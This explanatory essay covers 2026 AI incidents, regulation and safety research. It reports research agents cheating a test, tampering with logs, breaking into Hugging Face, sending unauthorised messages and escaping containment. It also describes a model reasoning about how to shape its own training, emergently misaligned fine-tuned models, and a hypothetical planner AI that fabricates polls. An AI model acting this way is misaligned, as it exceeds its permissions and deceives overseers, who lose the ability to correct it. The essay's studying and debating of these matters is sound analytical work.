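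There is good evidence that AI agents have used forbidden means to pursue their assigned goals. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents that wanted access for its own sake would have had no particular reason to focus on the hardest tasks. Claude also kept working on its assigned exercise in all six runs.

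But this doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents kept going for days after most of them had the right answers. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They had read about a public version of the test that also checks *how* an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

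One would expect training that rewards high scores to produce agents this focused on scoring. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where an agent earns its reward in a way nobody intended. In an older example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. OpenAI believes the agents carried this messaging over from exercises in which they were allowed to cooperate.

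OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Training the same model without the flawed rewards and repeating the test would provide stronger evidence. Still, the two explanations fit together well: the agents were trying to pass the test, and training had taught them that forbidden methods work.

The case for a lasting goal is much weaker. Some agents dropped their own tasks to gather access for the group, which they called a "swarm". One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then took it after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This looks more like adopting a goal from other agents than having a lasting one. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. If the research model had a strong goal of its own, its copies should have behaved more alike.

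Anthropic likewise found no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This is fair for the model that stopped but generous to Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a company was real. Its designers presumably didn't intend that. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than it would be for a simpler machine, because investigators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, which might leave out what matters most.

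The best evidence that an AI system could develop something like a lasting goal comes from another language model, GLM-5.3, developed in China. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published in October 2026, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, reported that the model occasionally reasoned during training about how its actions would shape future models, although nobody had prompted it to. If a model chooses its answers to influence how training changes it, developers can't rely on training to correct its goals.

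GLM-5.3 did this only occasionally, and it seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo worries that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. The report therefore shows one ingredient of a lasting goal, but it doesn't show a model attacking anyone to pursue one, and it can't explain what happened at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

OpenAI first slowed down in August, when it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its next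 model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety framework.

A smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's reforms, says that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. This was much faster than the seven weeks in the earlier incident, but staff needed two and a half hours to stop the job, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

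OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and continually has groups of its strongest models try to get out. If a model does reach the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job. For other problems, a person can order a halt. *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out these orders and stops a model's output within 35 seconds. It works even if researchers haven't built an off switch into their own programs, and output also stops if Control Room breaks down.

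The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model, so the decision is now the slowest step. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The agents at Hugging Face averaged about five actions a minute. At that pace, a model would take about three actions in 35 seconds, but around 150 in half an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, which makes sense if an unnecessary halt wastes only some computing time.

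OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each transition. During the first stage, research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring, much as biologists in the 1970s kept the organisms they understood least behind the strongest barriers. Employees then use the model in their ordinary work, and in the third stage the company releases it to the public.

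The move to employees' everyday work is the riskiest part of this plan. 日本時事新聞 explains that a model at that stage can reach the internet, the staff's messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI monitors all such use and tests beforehand whether the model tends to evade restrictions. But it says alignment research is not yet good enough to rely on alignment alone during the research stage. This step removes most of the containment, so the review before it has to be strict.

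A *safety case* could make such reviews more rigorous. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases, which require the developer to show why a system is safe instead of leaving others to show that it isn't. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

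These are serious reforms, and the pauses slowed OpenAI down in a competitive market. The reforms are also voluntary, and the company's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee them. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, which is a useful check, although the safety group decides if people disagree.

### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

Laws against hacking are hard to apply to these incidents because such laws generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to break into anything. The EU's AI Act looks more suitable because it requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers their models present, regardless of intent. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

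*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's official position in early December was that it was still assessing the replies.

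The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that both incidents are therefore outside the Commission's authority because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' argument seems strongest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to sell that model. It is weaker for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic put on the market.

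An exemption for research is reasonable as long as the effects stay in the laboratory. Hugging Face was not part of any experiment, and a company whose credentials are stolen suffers the same harm whether or not the model that took them was for sale. Developers also tend to run their models with the fewest safeguards during tests, so a broad exemption would remove legal oversight when containment matters most. American rules on dangerous pathogens, by contrast, focus on the research stage.

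If the Commission loses this argument, lawmakers could narrow the exemption to research that stays contained. OpenAI might not object to the principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

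## Which rules against misuse also restrain a misaligned system

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user behind them, so a safeguard designed to detect malicious users would not have detected anyone. Shah and colleagues organise their safety plan around this difference between misuse and misalignment. In misuse, the user is the adversary, and the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from that person. A misaligned AI system is itself the adversary and already has those abilities. An order for synthetic DNA has to pass several checks, so it is a good test of which safeguards work in both cases.

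### One DNA order with two possible culprits

Suppose a malicious person wants a gene from a dangerous virus and plans the work with an AI model. Or suppose a university laboratory lets an AI agent run experiments and buy supplies, and the agent orders the same gene for a purpose nobody gave it. As far as anyone knows, no agent has done this.

The model may refuse to help the malicious person, although persistent people can often get around refusals. When the agent orders the gene itself, nobody has asked for anything harmful, so there is no request to refuse. Safety training might have made the agent less likely to order the gene, but if it has placed the order, that training has failed.

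Account monitoring has a similar weakness. The developer can scan the malicious person's questions and ban the account, but the scientists' questions to their agent are innocent. Monitoring helps in the scientists' case only if it also covers what the agent writes and does.

The supplier then checks the customer. This stops many people who have no connection to a real laboratory, but the agent orders through a genuine account, and everything the supplier looks up is true. A phone call is more useful. A malicious scientist will lie about the order, while an honest one will say that she never placed it. (If the laboratory also lets the agent answer its messages, the supplier needs to reach a person.)

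Sequence screening works equally well in both cases, because the software compares the letters of the order with known dangers, whoever typed them.

Finally, somebody has to do the experiment. The malicious person needs equipment and skill, and the agent needs staff who will follow its instructions or machines it can control. The need for physical work probably hinders the agent at least as much as the person now, but automated laboratories will weaken this barrier.

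The table gives invented figures for the share of orders that get past each check.

| Check | Does it work on the agent? | Person's orders that get past | Agent's orders that get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | No | 50% | 100% |
| Account monitoring | Less well | 50% | 80% |
| Customer identity | No, unless the supplier reaches a scientist | 25% | 100% |
| Sequence screening | Equally well | 10% | 10% |
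| Laboratory access | Equally well, for now | 40% | 40% |
| All five | | 0.25% | 3.2% |

If the checks fail independently, about 0.25% of the person's orders succeed, compared with about 3% of the agent's. Nearly all the protection against the agent comes from sequence screening and the laboratory. Without sequence screening, 32% of the agent's orders would succeed, compared with 2.5% of the person's.

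The laboratory could close most of this gap with little effort by requiring a scientist to approve every purchase. If she caught nine in ten of the agent's improper orders, the agent's success rate would fall from 3.2% to 0.32%. The rule would not stop a malicious scientist, who could approve her own order.

In general, a check on a material or an act works whether a human or an AI is acting. A check on the user's intentions fails when the user is innocent but the model is misaligned, and a check inside the model is only as reliable as the model. Repairing a software flaw, for example, stops both human and AI attackers from exploiting it. Verified access for biologists does not restrain a misaligned model and may make it more dangerous, because the trusted accounts have the weakest filters.

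A check on a material has to be out of the system's reach, since agents in OpenAI's test tried to tamper with logs. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training also restrains a misaligned model, because this measure doesn't depend on the model's goals.

Where a malicious person and a misaligned system are both involved, Shah and colleagues expect that developers can mostly combine the safeguards for each.

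### The bad principal problem

An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would not be misaligned, but it could still cause harm if the owner wanted it to. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the *bad principal problem*, where the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. Better alignment makes the system more useful to a principal who wants to do harm. It also makes the system less risky for that principal, who might otherwise hesitate to rely on something that could cause a catastrophic accident.

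A government that wants to spy on its population needs thousands of people, some of whom may refuse or talk to journalists. Shah and colleagues point out that with automation, a malicious person needs less help from others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* argues that even perfectly aligned systems could contribute to catastrophe through war, totalitarian rule or the decay of social order. It considers war perhaps the most worrying, because new technologies have often been destructive in war and some AI-enabled weapons seem feasible soon.

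The problem doesn't arise when a customer misuses a company's chatbot against the company's wishes. The company is the principal in that case, so a chatbot better aligned with it refuses more of these requests. Guest and colleagues mention an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible, but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, its answer suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named some of them. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it.

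The opposite design, a system that overrides people when it thinks they are wrong, is also dangerous because it might resist a sensible owner as well as a wicked one. In a scenario from Shah and colleagues, an AI system helps to plan a city and becomes convinced that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It believes that the residents would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. This leaves the planners without the evidence they need to correct the mistake.

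One compromise is to rank the people whose instructions the system follows. The developer sets limits, and users can direct the system within them. Most commercial chatbots work this way, and the arrangement protects against malicious customers but not against a malicious developer.

Another option is to let a system refuse but not resist. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes roughly this approach. Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector, even if Anthropic gives the order, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to prevent its own retraining. But a determined owner can retrain the system until it no longer objects. Retraining takes time and needs staff who are willing to do it, so refusal would hinder a malicious owner more than perfect obedience would, but it wouldn't stop one.

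The remaining protection has to come from outside the system. Guest and colleagues want governments to use licences and control of large computing clusters to keep malicious groups from training powerful models. They also recommend better security around model weights and limits on releasing the most powerful models. These are mainly checks on materials, so they would also restrict where a misaligned system could run.

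While nobody can verify an AI system's judgement, the best of these designs seems to be a system that refuses harmful orders but doesn't resist correction. If it refuses something harmless, people can correct it, whereas a mistaken system that resists correction may go on doing damage. But licences and computing controls are weakest when the malicious owner is the government that administers them.

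### Emergent misalignment

A malicious owner may not get an obedient system either. In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to do one harmful thing and found that the models also misbehaved in many other ways. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open-weight model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, without any warning to the user. When the researchers asked about unrelated matters, some answers said AI should enslave humanity, and one suggested that a user tired of her husband have him killed. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

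The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), the rate reached about 50% in newer and more capable models. But the 20% figure came from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 6%.

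In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The code therefore can't be the whole cause, and the models apparently also learned something about the intention behind it. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared how the insecure examples would change a model with and without the teaching request, and found that the two sets often pushed it in unrelated or opposite directions, although the code was identical.

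Giordani also found that a misaligned model gave harmful sentences about the same probability as the model had before its safety training. He concludes that the insecure code had eroded that training rather than taught the model anything new. A later study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, suggests what models learn before safety training. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to deceptive or manipulative characters. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination. No developer could remove all such stories from training data without losing much of literature.

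It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they misbehaved elsewhere. In 5 of 7 affected runs, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid the wider misbehavior and keep at least 90% of the skill.

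Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but doubt how robust it is. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses it, but in their experiments this apparent recovery mostly disappeared once the good and bad answers were of similar length. They used a single model and mainly financial advice, so their result gives more reason to doubt the quick reversal than to dismiss the effect.

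Some fixes may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour seemed fine in standard tests, but misbehaved when their instructions placed them in a coding job. Stopping training early has a similar limit. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with two large models. Under hostile questioning, one behaved much like the fully trained version, although the other held up well.

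The management researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré told Science Media Centre Spain that the danger is small for ordinary users, because they use models without this kind of training. It is larger for organisations that fine-tune models or buy fine-tuned ones. He warns that such a model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions. A company that tests only for misuse would miss this problem. Rules for fine-tuning should therefore require tests on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning, in the setting where people will use the model.

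### Laws and codes that cover both threats

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act, deals with misuse and misalignment in one procedure. The part for the most advanced models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines levels of risk, tests its model against them, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

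The levels must refer to what a model can do, and may also refer to what it tends to do. Ability is a good basis for judging the risk of misuse, because if a model can help build a weapon and has millions of users, one of them will probably ask it to. The risk from misalignment depends just as much on tendencies, since a model that could escape but never tries to is not dangerous in this respect. But tendencies are hard to measure in models that detect signs of a test, so relying mostly on abilities is more cautious.

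The code's security rules also cover both threats. The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes AI models among "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so a company must protect a model's weights from the model itself. However, the rules exempt any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but it makes less sense for a misaligned model, which could escape and do damage regardless of what other models are available.

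California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by its results. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
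- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers misuse, and the last clause covers misalignment. The middle clause is the most useful of the three because it concerns the act. Prosecutors usually have to show intent, but this clause applies whether a criminal started the agent or nobody did.

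Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one evades oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, every three months by default. If the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests, these rules on paper cover more of a developer's internal work than the Act does.

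Developers must also report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, but this duty is narrower. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the intrusions of July 2026 probably wouldn't qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to undermine controls can also count, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents that tampered with logs at OpenAI met that description. A duty to report every unauthorised intrusion would be simpler.

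New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on the Californian law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline matters more for a misaligned system than for most misuse, because a system that has escaped may still be active, and other organisations can't look for it until they know about the escape.

All these rules apply only to the largest developers, partly to spare small companies. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The EU presumes that a model is among the most advanced at 10^25. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, when they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. A threshold can also be too high, because better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing. California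 will review its definitions every year from 2027.

The rules don't fully cover either threat when the owner is a government. The bad principal problem is most serious there, because the principal also writes the laws. SB 53 expressly excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, though a state legislature may have had little choice about that.

### Whether such rules can be enough

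Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think rules of this kind can keep AI under control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model, because the model seldom has information about a request's purpose. For misalignment, they rely on familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. The DNA order supports placing defences outside the model, since only the checks there worked on both culprits.

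They also argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using in business. This is true of a very unreliable system, but Guest and colleagues describe a *dangerous valley*, where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring society $50 billion in total. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, but the developer, which is worth $100 billion, could lose at most that amount. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while society gains only if it is below 0.5%. Research that lowers the chance from 20% to 5% would therefore leave society worse off on average, because the developer would then release the system. Licensing could prevent this if the licensing body weighed the losses to everyone.

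Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think no such rules would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, and that a system much more intelligent than people would pursue them at humanity's expense. Rules for users can't prevent harm that the system itself causes. Even a check on materials fails if the system finds a way around it that the designers didn't foresee.

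The disagreement depends largely on whether people will have time to learn from smaller failures. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing the human level, and find it plausible that AI research will speed itself up. But they also expect abilities to grow fairly smoothly as computing and research increase, which would let developers test safeguards on weaker systems before they need them for stronger ones. The incidents of July 2026 partly fit this expectation, because they caused limited damage and led to better controls. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in familiar methods, since OpenAI had monitoring programs but hadn't switched them on for the test.

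Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of much more powerful AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by their colleagues Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists what governments would need for a halt. Governments would control the advanced chips that AI runs on, which come from a few dozen factories. These chips are a chokepoint much like the one in synthetic DNA. Controlling them would address both threats, because neither a malicious group nor a misaligned system can train a powerful model without them. Governments could start tracking shipments of new chips today, but chips that reliably report their own location and use are far from ready.

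Some of the other measures, such as following the movements of leading AI researchers and possibly restricting powerful home computers, would be hard to accept in a free country. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that waiting would require even more intrusive control. A government with sole control of the chips could also become the bad principal that no outside rule restrains. Tracking chip shipments is much easier to justify than a halt, because it costs little, restricts no research and would keep a halt possible if the evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view grew stronger.
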